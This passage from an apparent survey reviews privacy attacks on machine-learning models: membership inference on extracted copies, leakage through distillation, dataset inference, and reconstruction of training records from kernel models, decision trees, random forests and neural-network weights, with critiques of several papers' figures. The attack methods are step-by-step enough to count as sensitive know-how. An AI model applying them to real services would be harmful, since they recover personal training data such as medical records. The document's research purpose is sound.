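The attacker starts with a small set of real records, 150 for Location and 1,000 each for Purchase and Texas. In each round, the attacker makes four altered versions of every record by flipping a few of its yes-or-no features at random. The next steps come from Karmakar and Basu's method. The attacker keeps the altered records about which the current copy is least certain and thins them to a varied subset. The attacker then finds the earlier queries on which the copy fitted the victim's answers worst, sends the victim the records in the subset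 closest to those queries, and retrains the copy with the new labels.

The table gives the results for each copy and for the same membership attack on the victim. The last two columns describe the membership attack.

| Dataset | Model | Fidelity | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Copy, 1,000 queries | 0.474 | 0.425 | 0.597 | 0.590 |
| Location | Copy, 10,000 queries | 0.769 | 0.576 | 0.783 | 0.836 |
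| Location | Copy, 100,000 queries | 0.913 | 0.600 | 0.883 | 0.896 |
| Location | Victim | – | 0.608 | 0.887 | 0.892 |
| Purchase | Copy, 10,000 queries | 0.592 | 0.576 | 0.563 | 0.566 |
| Purchase | Copy, 100,000 queries | 0.727 | 0.620 | 0.680 | 0.715 |
| Purchase | Copy, 1 million queries | 0.962 | 0.651 | 0.850 | 0.865 |
| Purchase | Victim | – | 0.651 | 0.849 | 0.873 |
| Texas | Copy, 10,000 queries | 0.548 | 0.423 | 0.529 | 0.521 |
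| Texas | Copy, 100,000 queries | 0.780 | 0.506 | 0.709 | 0.716 |
| Texas | Copy, 1 million queries | 0.886 | 0.512 | 0.766 | 0.811 |
| Texas | Victim | – | 0.513 | 0.810 | 0.842 |

With the largest budgets, the copies leaked almost as much as the victim on Location and Purchase. The attack's accuracy on the copy was within one percentage point of its accuracy on the victim for these two datasets, but 4.4 points lower for Texas. The one-point figure given in the abstract therefore doesn't hold for Texas.

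Oksuz and colleagues do not compare their copies with the correct-label baseline, which would take one query per record. Based on the victims' reported accuracies, it would score about 0.70 on Location, 0.67 on Purchase and 0.73 on Texas. The smallest copies all did worse. With 100,000 queries, the Purchase copy was only one point better than the baseline and the Texas copy was two points worse. Even a million queries gained only about three points on Texas. The copies clearly beat the baseline on Location, by 8 points with 10,000 queries and 18 with 100,000, and on Purchase, by 18 points with a million.

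On these victim models, the baseline would classify more than half of non-members as members. An attack on the copy can use a stricter threshold, so it could be more useful even at the same accuracy. However, Oksuz and colleagues do not report true-positive rates at low false-positive rates.

### Two errors in the LoMime paper

The paper's description of the membership rule conflicts with the usual one. In its equations, a record is a member if it lies within the threshold distance of the copy's boundary, so the attack would pick out the records nearest the boundary. Direct attacks pick out the records furthest from the boundary, because members tend to lie further away than non-members.

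This is probably a mistake in the write-up rather than in the experiment. The researchers set the threshold at the largest distance they measured for a set of random inputs, which makes sense if records beyond it count as members. The reversed rule would also normally score below 50% on an overfitted victim, but the reported accuracy on the Location victim is 88.7%. Anyone who reimplements the attack from the equations should check the direction first.

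The text also gives an attack accuracy of 0.850 and an AUC of 0.865 for the Purchase copy made with 100,000 queries. In the table, these figures belong to the copy made with a million queries, and the 100,000-query copy scores 0.680 and 0.715. The text's conclusion that an attacker can recover most of the leakage on Purchase with far fewer queries is therefore based on the wrong figures. According to the table, most of the gain came from the last 900,000 queries.

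### When a copy pays for itself

Oksuz and colleagues assume that a direct attack takes 10,000 queries per record. At that rate, a copy made with a million queries saves queries once the attacker tests more than 100 records, or 1% of the 10,000 training records in Purchase or Texas. The Location copy made with 100,000 queries saves queries after ten records. If a direct attack needed only 2,500 queries per record, as on images, these thresholds would be four times as high.

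Testing 20,000 people directly at 10,000 queries per person would take 200 million queries, which would cost $20,000 at 10 cents per thousand. The copy would cost $100, however many people the attacker tested. The correct-label baseline would cost $2 for the same 20,000 people, so on Texas the attacker would pay $98 more to use the copy and gain about three points of accuracy.

### How traces reach a copy

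Research on distillation shows that a model's answers about other inputs can carry traces of its training examples. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", much as an attacker trains a copy on the outputs of a victim model. Some developers have used distillation to protect privacy, reasoning that a student never trained on the teacher's data cannot reveal it.

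In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this theory with the likelihood-ratio attack. They trained many teachers, some with a given example and some without, distilled each into a student and compared the students' scores for that example. They first removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10 so that the student's data would not repeat the teacher's. Distillation made membership inference less accurate on average, but many examples remained almost as exposed. For 5% of examples, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 points on CIFAR-10, 5 points on Purchase and 4 points on Texas.

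The researchers then looked for the trace in the teacher's answers. One teacher's training set included a photograph of a red parrot with the label "bird". From the teacher's scores for ten other images, the researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the training set. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others showed objects with similar red colours, which the teacher gave slightly higher "bird" scores if it had trained on the parrot. A student trained on these scores learns the same association, so its scores for the parrot also depend on whether the teacher trained on it, even though the student never did.

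Hard labels would hide much of this evidence. Suppose training on the parrot raises the "bird" logit of a red car from 1 to 2, while its "car" logit is 6. The label is "car" either way. It would change only if the image was already close to the boundary between the two classes. A copy trained only on labels can still contain some of the evidence if the attacker queries inputs near the boundary, but finding those inputs may take many queries.

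Jagielski and colleagues tested distillation with nearly hard labels, though not with hard labels themselves. They divided the teacher's logits by a number, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature below one makes the scores more extreme, and at 0.1 the highest score is usually close to one. Lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 cut the true-positive rate to about a quarter at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so some of the trace survived.

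Language models show the same effect. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on about 5,500 private instruction-response pairs, and students on a separate set of the same size. Both sets and the non-members came from the same collection, so the attack could not succeed by recognizing a different dataset. The best membership attack on the students reached an AUC between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the distillation method. Most of these methods train the student on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which reveal far more than a single label.

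### Testing many examples at once

An owner who suspects that a rival has copied their model can look for traces of their training data in the suspect model. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proposes measuring how far the owner's training examples lie from the suspect model's decision boundary and comparing those distances with the distances for examples the owner never used. The difference may be too small to identify any single training example, but averaging over many examples can make it detectable.

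Maini and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier. Each input has some features that determine its label and D features of pure noise, each with variance σ². After one pass over m training examples, the weights on the noise features are the sum of the examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label of +1 or −1. A training example's noise matches one term of this sum, so its margin is larger than a new example's by Dσ² on average.

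The other terms add random variation with a standard deviation of about √(mD)σ². With 900 noise features and 50,000 training examples, the bonus is 900σ² and the standard deviation is about 6,700σ². The best threshold would be right about a single example only 53% of the time, but a test that averages over all 50,000 examples would almost certainly detect the difference.

For neural networks, "Dataset Inference: Ownership Resolution in Machine Learning" estimated an example's distance to the decision boundary from labels alone, by moving the example in random directions until its label changed. It tested this on a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on the victim's labels for 500,000 other photographs. With only ten training examples, the difference between training and other examples was 1.01 on the paper's scale, with a p-value of about 0.0001. The difference was 1.82 on the victim and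 −0.40 on an independently trained model. On a label-only copy of a CIFAR-100 classifier, it was 0.11, with a p-value of about 0.1, which is too weak to support an accusation of theft.

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, raise a serious objection to the CIFAR-10 result. Maini and colleagues trained their independent model on the same public examples they used to calibrate the test, which may have made the test less likely to flag it. Szyller and colleagues instead split the CIFAR-10 training set in half and trained a victim on one half and an independent model on the other. When they repeated the test, the independent model showed a difference of 1.14, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, although it was trained on neither group of examples being compared. That is larger than the 1.01 for the label-only copy in the original study. The two experiments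 used different data, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a difference of about one on this scale does not prove that a model carries traces of the victim's training set.

The person making the copy can also reduce the difference. Szyller and colleagues trained a model on the victim's own training images, altering each one during training to fool the model. This lowered the difference to 0.12, but it also lowered accuracy from 92% to 86%. A thief might accept the lower accuracy to avoid detection, but an attacker who wants to infer membership should avoid this kind of training because it could remove the signal they need.

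### Why fidelity is a poor guide to leakage

In the results from Oksuz and colleagues, copies with higher fidelity leaked more on every dataset, but copies with similar fidelity did not always leak the same amount. Subtracting 0.5 from each AUC and dividing the copy's result by the victim's gives the share of the victim's advantage over guessing that the copy retained. This share was 86% for the Location copy with a fidelity of 0.769 and 63% for the Texas copy with a fidelity of 0.780.

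Test accuracy is an even worse guide. That Texas copy labelled 50.6% of new records correctly, against 51.3% for the victim. A thief would have been satisfied with it, since nine times as many additional queries improved its accuracy by less than one point. But those queries raised the membership attack's AUC from 0.716 to 0.811.

Researchers usually measure a copy's fidelity on new records, but the traces of training lie around the members. A copy can therefore agree with the victim on nearly all new records and still miss the small shifts in the boundary that particular members caused. Fidelity also ignores each record's distance from the boundary, which is what a distance attack measures.

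Errors in distance harm membership inference most at low false-positive rates. Suppose a copy places 40 of 10,000 non-members too far from the boundary, so that they rank above every member. The AUC falls by at most 0.004, and fidelity need not change. But an attacker who allows a false-positive rate of 0.1% can misclassify only ten non-members, and so must set the threshold too high to identify any members.

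The Texas copies show signs of this problem. Oksuz and colleagues report that even with a million queries, the copy's ROC curve stayed below the victim's at low false-positive rates. They suggest that the boundary is harder to reproduce when records have many features that are mostly zero. Their choice of queries may also have contributed. Each Texas record has 6,170 features, and the attacker flipped each one with 0.5% probability, or about 31 per record. Most queries therefore stayed close to the 1,000 starting records and may have revealed little about the boundary around unusual patients.

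Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, found a similar problem with averages in language models. They studied a form of distillation in which the teacher receives a confidential answer with each question and the student receives only the question. For one student, the average loss on the confidential answers gave an AUC of 0.516. The researchers also compared the student's probability for each token of newly generated text with the highest probability from eight models trained without the records. The student's probability was higher for only 7% of tokens, but these provided most of the evidence of membership. An attack that gave them more weight reached an average AUC of 0.875 across 15 students, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each. These students, unlike an extracted copy, had trained on the members' questions, and the main attack needed token probabilities.

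Jagielski and colleagues' distillation results are less reassuring for people whose data is in a training set. The examples most exposed in the teacher also tended to be the most exposed in the student, so a copy may keep traces of unusual records. However, their students learned from full scores, and their attack used 100 shadow models to calibrate the threshold for each example. Oksuz and colleagues trained the copy on labels alone and applied one threshold to all records. An attacker could combine the two methods by training several shadow models, some with the target record and some without it, extracting a copy of each in the same way as the victim, and comparing the copies.

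## Training examples recovered from extracted kernel, linear and tree models

In a few experiments, attackers who had no records recovered training content from a copy of the victim model. Membership tests, by contrast, require the attacker to already have the record. The recovery worked because some models store training examples in their formula, and others have weights that blend or count those examples. Most of these attacks used confidence scores, and the most complete reconstructions used the model file.

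### Kernel models that contain their training examples

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues extracted a kernel logistic regression, a classifier whose formula includes some of its own training examples, called representers. For an input x, the logit of class i is

z_i = Σ α_{i,r} K(x, x_r) + β_i,

where the sum runs over the representers x_1 to x_s and K(x, x_r) is the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x_r‖²), a bump centred on the representer.

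As with ordinary logistic regression, every score the victim returns gives the attacker one equation. Here the unknowns include the representers as well as the weights α and the constants β, so solving the equations also recovers the representers, which are training examples.

Suppose a two-class model takes one blood measurement, x, as input and has one representer, a patient whose measurement is 3. The logit for "ill" exceeds the logit for "healthy" by 4·exp(−(x − 3)²) − 1. The model returns a score for "ill" of 0.62 at both x = 2 and x = 4. Since the kernel is symmetric, the patient's measurement must be halfway between these two values.

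Tramèr and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with 64 pixels each. Their first model had ten classes and 20 randomly chosen representers, which gave 1,490 unknowns, made up of 1,280 pixels, 200 weights and ten constants. They collected 50,000 equations, which would take 5,000 queries at ten scores each. Starting from random images, they adjusted all the unknowns by gradient descent until the copy's scores matched the victim's. The paper shows five of the stored digits beside the closest recovered images as evidence that individual training examples leak, but gives no measure of error for all 20.

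The attacker in this test knew how many representers the model had. Guessing too many does no harm, because the extra ones can have a weight of zero. To test guessing too few, the researchers built a second model that stored all 1,257 training digits and attacked it as if it stored ten. They used 10,000 equations to solve for the 750 unknowns. The recovered images resembled the average training image of each digit. With only ten representers to imitate ten classes, the best fit probably puts one near the middle of each class. An average of more than a hundred sevens shows the general shape of a seven but doesn't reveal any one person's handwriting. The researchers did not try to recover all the stored digits, which would have meant solving for about 93,000 unknowns.

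An attacker who sees only labels could still find the patient in the one-input example. The label changes at 1.82 and 4.18, and their midpoint is again 3. With more inputs, the boundary around a single isolated representer is a sphere centred on it. When many kernels overlap, the boundary has no such simple shape, and the digit experiments did not test this case.

The researchers extracted another kernel classifier, the support vector machine, using only the labels it returned. With about 2,050 queries on average, their copies agreed with the victims on more than 99% of inputs. But they trained each copy on their own queries, so its support vectors come from those queries and reveal none of the victim's training examples.

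### Faces from an extracted linear model

Model inversion starts from an arbitrary image and changes its pixels to raise the model's confidence in a chosen class. This is easiest with the model's weights, which show how each pixel affects the confidence. Without them, an attacker has to estimate those effects from many queries.

Tramèr and colleagues inverted a face recognition model with far fewer queries by extracting a copy of it first. The victim was a softmax regression, a linear classifier with several classes, that recognized 40 people from photographs of 10,304 pixels and had 412,160 weights. An earlier attack had inverted the same model directly, using about 20,600 queries for each face, so all 40 faces would take around 800,000. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to build a copy whose confidence scores differed from the victim's by about 0.001. They then inverted the copy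 for all 40 people without querying the victim again.

The copy thus needed about one-twentieth as many queries as direct inversion, though it would save queries only for an attacker who wanted more than two faces. The saving in time was smaller. The researchers estimated that direct inversion of all 40 faces would take 16 hours, while the copy took ten hours to compute and less than one hour to query.

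The paper also gives 41,216 as the number of equations and says there were too few to determine all the weights. But each query returns 40 scores, so 41,216 queries would give about 1.6 million equations, which is more than enough. If the figure counts equations, about 1,030 queries would have produced them, and the saving would be much larger than the paper reports.

The faces recovered from the copy looked the same as those obtained by inverting the true model, which shows that the copy was good enough for inversion but not that the faces matched particular photographs. In a softmax regression, each training step adds photographs of a person to that person's weights and subtracts photographs of other people, so the weights are a blend of many photographs, and inversion turns the blend into a face. *SoK*, the 2025 review of reconstruction attacks, notes that some researchers reject model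 inversion as a reconstruction method for this reason, and that the result depends heavily on the starting image. Later attacks search only among images that a generative model can produce, which makes the faces look more natural but does not make them training photographs.

Extraction from Amazon's service revealed statistics about the whole training set, which don't identify anyone. Before fitting a logistic regression, Amazon divided each numeric feature into bins that held equal numbers of training examples. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bins by changing one feature at a time and watching for jumps in the score. With ten bins for income, for example, the edges would show the incomes that divide the training set into tenths. The attack on a model trained on census data took 1,485 queries, including those needed to extract the weights.

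### Inversion from labels alone

If the boundaries between a softmax regression's classes connect, knowing them exactly determines the differences between its logits up to one common multiplier, as in logistic regression. Inverting an exact copy extracted using only predicted labels should therefore produce face images much like those from inverting the true model.

Extracting the face model from labels alone is difficult because it takes so many queries. On other softmax models, Tramèr and colleagues used 100 label-only queries per unknown to get above 99.9% agreement. At that rate, extracting the face model would take 41 million queries, about 50 times as many as directly inverting all 40 faces with confidence scores.

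Two later attacks invert the victim model using only its predicted labels, without first extracting a copy. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla and Chen, 2022) queries points on a sphere around the current image and uses the labels to estimate the direction of the target class's centre. On face recognition, the attack outperformed an existing attack that used confidence scores and roughly matched one that used the model's weights. Inversion therefore does not require confidence scores, but an attack that aims for the centre of a class recovers what is typical of that class.

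The other attack, from Ye, Zhu and colleagues' *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022), uses the victim's error rate to calculate the median distance from a set of records to the boundary. It converts this distance into artificial confidence scores and trains a second model to reconstruct records from them.

### Finding the paths through a decision tree

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests, such as whether a patient is over 60. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the label and a confidence score. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label and score, so the scores do not vary smoothly with the input and the equation-solving method fails.

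Tramèr and colleagues instead used the label and score to identify the leaf. Suppose a 50-year-old patient gets the answer "ill, 0.87". The attacker changes only the age and, by repeatedly halving the search range, finds that the answer changes at 40 and 60. The leaf therefore covers ages from 40 to 60. The attacker repeats this for every other feature, then explores each new leaf found along the way. For features with a fixed list of values, such as blood type, the attacker tries each value.

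BigML's service also accepted queries with missing features. When a query reached a split on a missing feature, the service returned the prediction at that node. An attacker could start with an empty query and fill in one feature at a time. Only the feature used in the first split would change the prediction, so the attacker could identify that split and repeat the process down the tree.

The table shows results for four public BigML trees. Each percentage is the share of test records on which the copy and the victim agreed, with the number of queries in brackets.

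| Tree | Leaves | Distinct answers | Complete queries | Incomplete queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax records | 318 | 318 | 100% (101,057) | 100% (29,609) |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 92.5% (3,652) | 100% (4,013) |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 87.2% (42,324) | 99.7% (21,808) |
| Credit risk | 26 | 25 | 100% (1,722) | 100% (1,150) |

The attack can miss a split when the leaves on both sides give the same answer. This happened with the spam tree. With complete queries, the copy agreed with the victim on every randomly generated input tested, but on only 87.2% of the test emails.

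Without confidence scores, a tree with two classes can return only two distinct answers, which makes the problem much worse. Tramèr and colleagues did not test tree extraction from labels alone. *TrEEStealer* (2026), which compares their query attack with one that monitors the hardware running the tree, found that confidence scores can make the query attack considerably more accurate and efficient.

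### Exact copies of forests

A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its score doesn't identify a leaf in any one tree. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that attackers could make only rough copies of such models. In 2025, another group showed how to copy them exactly using labels and counterfactual explanations.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack that starts with a box containing all possible inputs. The attacker queries the centre of the box and asks for the nearest input within it that has a different label. If the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the nearest such input is (0.5, 0.4), the label changes when the second feature crosses 0.4. The attacker splits the box there and repeats the process on each part. If a box contains no input with a different label, the attacker gives the whole box the centre's label. When no boxes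 remain to be split, the copy agrees with the victim model on every input.

The number of boxes can be very large. With ten thresholds on each of five features, the worst case is 322,101 queries. But in tests on forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of questions in the trees, probably because the trees in a large forest partly repeat each other. For single trees, the method used orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding.

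This exactness requires the service to let the attacker restrict the search for an explanation to a box, and to always find the nearest input with a different label. In the experiments, optimization software with access to the victim model computed these inputs. If a service used a faster method and missed such an input, the attacker could wrongly assign one label to an entire box.

The copy is also a single tree, however many trees the forest has. It reproduces the forest's decision boundary but does not recover the original trees or show how many training examples fell into any region.

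### Rebuilding a training set from a forest

The strongest reconstruction attack needs the number of training examples in each region. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker has the forest itself. The attack uses the questions in each tree and the number of training examples of each class that reached each leaf, both of which the popular software library scikit-learn stores by default.

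Suppose a training set contains two ill patients. One tree splits on smoking and another on fever, and each has one ill patient on either side of its split. These counts are consistent with either the smoker or the non-smoker having had the fever. A third tree that splits on smoking and then fever might show one ill smoker with a fever, which determines both records.

A real forest imposes thousands of such conditions. Ferry and colleagues give them to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy them all. Here the solver searches for each record's features, its class and the leaf it reached in each tree. Ferry and colleagues prove the problem is NP-hard, but the solver was still fast enough on the forests they tested.

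Researchers trained each random forest on 100 records from one of three datasets, which covered criminal records, census data and credit-card customers. Each record had 15 to 22 yes-or-no features. When every tree used all the records, the researchers could reconstruct the training set without error from the deepest forests. Reconstruction took less than four minutes on average for forests of 100 trees with unlimited depth.

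Many forests use bagging, in which each tree trains on a random sample that includes some records several times and omits others. Against these forests, the attack recovered about 90% to 95% of the data. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) reports that random guessing would get 74% to 79% of the features right on the same datasets, which makes the result less impressive. The main obstacle was determining how often each record appeared in each tree's sample. When Ferry and colleagues gave the attack an estimate of these counts based on the true records, reconstruction was nearly complete.

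In the largest test without bagging, the attack recovered 1,500 criminal records in about two hours, with a reported error of zero. The forest was 70.4% accurate on its training records and 65.0% accurate on new ones, so the correct-label baseline for membership inference would be only 52.7% accurate. Reconstruction does not need an overfitted model, because the counts describe the training set regardless of how well the forest classifies new records. For a numeric feature such as age, the attack can find only the interval between two thresholds that contains the value.

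Later work has extended reconstruction to other kinds of tree model. *TimberStrike* (2025) attacks boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. The attack applies to federated learning, where several organizations train a model together without pooling their records.

### Whether queries can supply the counts

For a single tree, an attacker might be able to calculate the counts from queries. Suppose the service accepts incomplete queries and returns the exact share of training examples in each class. At one question, the share of patients who are ill is 0.5 overall, 0.8 on the left branch and 0.3 on the right. If λ is the share of patients who went left, then 0.8λ + 0.3(1 − λ) = 0.5, so λ = 0.4. If 100 patients reached the question, 40 went left, of whom 32 were ill, and 60 went right, of whom 18 were ill.

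An attacker who knew the size of the training set could repeat this down the tree wherever the two branches had different shares. Tramèr and colleagues did not try this and used the scores only to tell leaves apart. BigML calculated its scores from a statistical confidence interval, so an attacker would first have to convert them to shares. Even the full set of counts from one tree would not reveal a patient's value for any feature that the tree did not test on that patient's path.

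A forest averages the outputs of its trees, which hides the counts in each leaf. Suppose two forests each have one tree that splits on age and one that splits on a protein level. Both trees in a forest are trained on the same 80 patients, but the two forests have different training sets. The table gives the number of ill patients in each leaf.

| Forest | Younger | Older | Low protein | High protein |
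|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 of 30 | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 21 of 30 |
| Second | 1 of 10 | 35 of 70 | 28 of 70 | 8 of 10 |

For an older patient with low protein, the first forest averages 0.6 and 0.3 and the second averages 0.5 and 0.4, so both return 0.45. The two forests also agree for the other three kinds of patient, so no complete query can distinguish them, even with exact scores. Yet one forest's training set had 30 younger patients and the other's had ten.

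Approximate counts could be enough. Gorgé and colleagues attacked forests whose developers had added random noise to the counts to protect privacy. In one test with ten trees trained on criminal records, the noise changed each count by about 1.5 on average, in leaves that held only about three records each. The attack still got 93% of the features right, compared with 79% for guessing. But it had every tree's questions and a separate noisy count for each class in each leaf, which the averaged answers do not provide.

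An attacker who sees only labels has even less information. Ferry and colleagues leave reconstruction without counts to future work, and suggest starting by assuming that each leaf contains at least one example of its predicted class. Gorgé and colleagues say that their attack would need a new objective and more unknowns if each leaf gave only its majority label. In both cases the attacker would still have the separate trees, whereas Khouna and colleagues' method produces an exact copy that merges them into one.

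According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), training data stays private only if the datasets that fit the attacker's observations are numerous enough or uninformative enough. By that standard, the labels from both forests in the table reveal little about the training data. Both forests classify a patient as ill only if the patient is older and has high protein, and a great many sets of 80 patients would produce the same rule.

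## What a neural network's weights reveal about its training examples

Kernel classifiers store training examples in a formula, and decision trees count them. Neural networks do neither, but if training runs for long enough, their weights come close to satisfying an equation that involves some of the examples. Anyone who has the weights can search for inputs that fit this equation, and on small networks the search has produced recognizable training images. Those experiments used the true weights, so an attacker who sees only the network's output labels would first have to calculate the weights.

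### Weights as a sum of gradients

The weights of a support vector machine are a weighted sum of its support vectors, w = Σ α_i y_i x_i. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar equation for neural networks, with gradients in place of the examples.

A two-class network can have a single output Φ(θ; x) whose sign gives the predicted label, +1 or −1. Here θ lists all the weights and biases, and the gradient ∇Φ(θ; x) lists how fast the output changes as each of them changes. The theory covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying θ by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. A ReLU network is homogeneous if it has no skip connections and no biases after the first layer.

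Once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training lowers the loss mostly by enlarging the weights. They grow without limit, but their direction settles. Earlier theorems show that, with the logistic loss and very small training steps, this direction approaches that of a stationary point of the following problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i Φ(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

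This is the support vector machine's problem with a network in place of the linear function. It can have many stationary points, and training need not reach the best one, but all of them satisfy

θ = Σ λ_i y_i ∇Φ(θ; x_i), with λ_i ≥ 0.

As in a support vector machine, the multipliers are zero for all but the margin examples, those with the smallest output margin.

If a network has one hidden layer and outputs the sum of v_j·ReLU(w_j·x) over its neurons j, the gradient of the output with respect to w_j is v_j·x when neuron j is active on x, and zero otherwise. The equation then gives w_j = v_j Σ λ_i y_i x_i, summed over the margin examples on which neuron j is active. Each neuron's weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of margin examples, and the examples in the sum differ from neuron to neuron.

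Suppose one neuron is active on patients A, B and C, and another only on A and B. Dividing each neuron's weights by its output weight v, then subtracting the second result from the first, cancels A and B and leaves a multiple of C's record. If the two results are (0.5, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.5), the difference is (0.3, 0.4), so C's two measurements are in the ratio 3 to 4. An attacker does not know which neurons to compare, so Haim and colleagues search numerically.

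### The search for training images

The attacker knows θ and looks for the examples x_i and multipliers λ_i. The search starts with random images, half of them assigned to each class, and adjusts them to minimize

‖θ − Σ λ_i y_i ∇Φ(θ; x_i)‖²

plus a penalty for negative multipliers and another for pixel values outside the permitted range. The number of candidate images should be at least twice the number of training images, so the attacker needs only an upper bound on the size of the training set. Surplus candidates do no harm, because they can duplicate other candidates or have multipliers of zero.

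Haim and colleagues trained one network to separate vehicles from animals in 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, and another to separate odd from even digits in 500 MNIST images. Both networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and trained for a million passes (epochs) through the training set. Both classified every training image correctly, with test accuracies of 77.6% on CIFAR-10 and 88.0% on MNIST. The researchers then ran 100 searches for the training images, using different settings. A typical search took about half an hour and produced 1,000 candidates.

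The paper's 45 best results for each network are slightly noisy, but each clearly resembles a particular training image. Model inversion on the same networks produced only blurry images typical of a class. In a test with 20 training points on a circle, the search recovered all 20, while inversion recovered seven.

The researchers chose these results by comparing each training image with all the candidates, averaging the closest matches and ranking the averages by similarity. An attacker would not have the training images and would have to pick out the real ones from 100,000 candidates, many of them noise. The experiment therefore shows that the weights contain the images, but not that an attacker could identify them.

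As the theory predicts, only images at or near the smallest output margin were reconstructed well, meaning they scored above about 0.4 on SSIM, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. Membership attacks based on distance instead pick out records far from the boundary, so a person whose record is safe from one attack may be exposed to the other.

Some of the theory's conditions did not matter much. The search also worked on a network with biases in all its hidden layers, on one trained on batches of 50 images, and on networks trained for only 10,000 epochs. The size of the starting weights mattered more. The main experiments used unusually small starting weights in the first layer, and the reconstructions were worse with ordinary ones, even for training sets of 10 or 50 images.

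### More classes, weight decay and pretrained models

Buzaglo and colleagues extended the method to multiple classes in 2023. An example's output margin is then the logit of its true class minus the largest other logit, and the gradient of this difference replaces y_i ∇Φ in the equation.

They also covered weight decay, a common penalty that adds ½δ‖θ‖² to the loss, where δ is a small positive number. When training converges, the gradient of the total loss is zero, so

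θ = −(1/δ) Σ ℓ′_i ∇Φ(θ; x_i),

where ℓ′_i is the rate at which example i's loss changes with the output. The weights are again a weighted sum of gradients, and this time the network need not be homogeneous or train forever. Every example contributes, but with the logistic loss its share shrinks as the network becomes more confident about it.

In 2024, Oz and colleagues applied the method to transfer learning, in which developers take a large pretrained image model and train a small classifier on its outputs. The attack reconstructs those outputs for the training images and then converts them back into pictures.

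Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) point out in *ImpMIA* that all these attacks have worked only on training sets of at most a few thousand examples, and mostly on simple fully connected networks.

### How the training algorithm changes the equation

The equation above applies to gradient descent, but many developers use other training algorithms. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares gradient descent with Adam, a widely used algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, and Muon, a newer one that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. In theory, all three approach a solution with a large margin, but each corresponds to a different measure of the weights' size, which changes the equation.

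For gradient descent, the weighted sum of gradients must point in the same direction as the whole list of weights. For Muon, it must match the dominant directions of each layer's matrix. For an idealized version of Adam, the equation depends only on which weights share the largest absolute value and on their signs. Habani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Adam's equation places no more independent constraints on the search than there are margin examples. Each example has hundreds or thousands of unknown pixel values, so there are too few constraints to determine the examples.

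The table gives the average SSIM of the best 30 reconstructions from networks trained on 500 images, without any penalty on pixel values. Haim and colleagues trained the gradient-descent networks for the two-class tasks.

| Task | Gradient descent | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, vehicle or animal | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

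The scores for gradient descent are below 0.4, the level both papers treat as recognizable. This seems to conflict with the pictures in the original study. The matching may explain some of the difference, because Habani and colleagues let each candidate match only one training image, whereas the original study took the best results from 100 searches.

Gradient descent did much better with fewer images and more training. On 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, with a penalty on pixel values, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.70 for Muon and 0.15 for Adam. According to the paper, all the networks were retrained for this comparison, but the scores for 500 photographs are identical to those in its earlier results, so those networks were probably not retrained. Gradient descent's drop from 0.62 to 0.23 as the training set grows may therefore be partly because the networks for 500 photographs were not trained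 enough.

Adam's low scores show only that this kind of search fails, and the weights may still contain traces of the training images. Habani and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm, but an attacker who had extracted the weights from queries might have to guess it.

### Other datasets that fit the same weights

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that many datasets unlike the real training set can fit a network's weights just as well as the real one does. When such datasets exist, a search for the training data cannot succeed.

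Merging examples can produce a different training set that is consistent with the same weights. Suppose two ill patients with blood measurements of 2 and 6 are both margin examples, activate the same neurons and have multipliers of 1 and 3. In a network with one hidden layer, they contribute 1·2 + 3·6 = 20 to the sum for each active neuron. One patient with a measurement of 5 and a multiplier of 4 would also contribute 20. That patient can also be split into two patients at 4 and 6, each with a multiplier of 2, provided that they activate the same neurons and receive the same label.

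In a network with one hidden layer, the split examples can be arbitrarily far apart if the training examples do not span the whole input space. Suppose, for example, that one pixel is black in every training image. Each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of these images, so the weight for that pixel is zero, and changing the pixel affects no neuron. The attacker could therefore replace an image with two copies, one with a value of 1,000 at that pixel and the other with −1,000, each with half the original's multiplier. The copies would fit the equation exactly and have the same output margins as the original.

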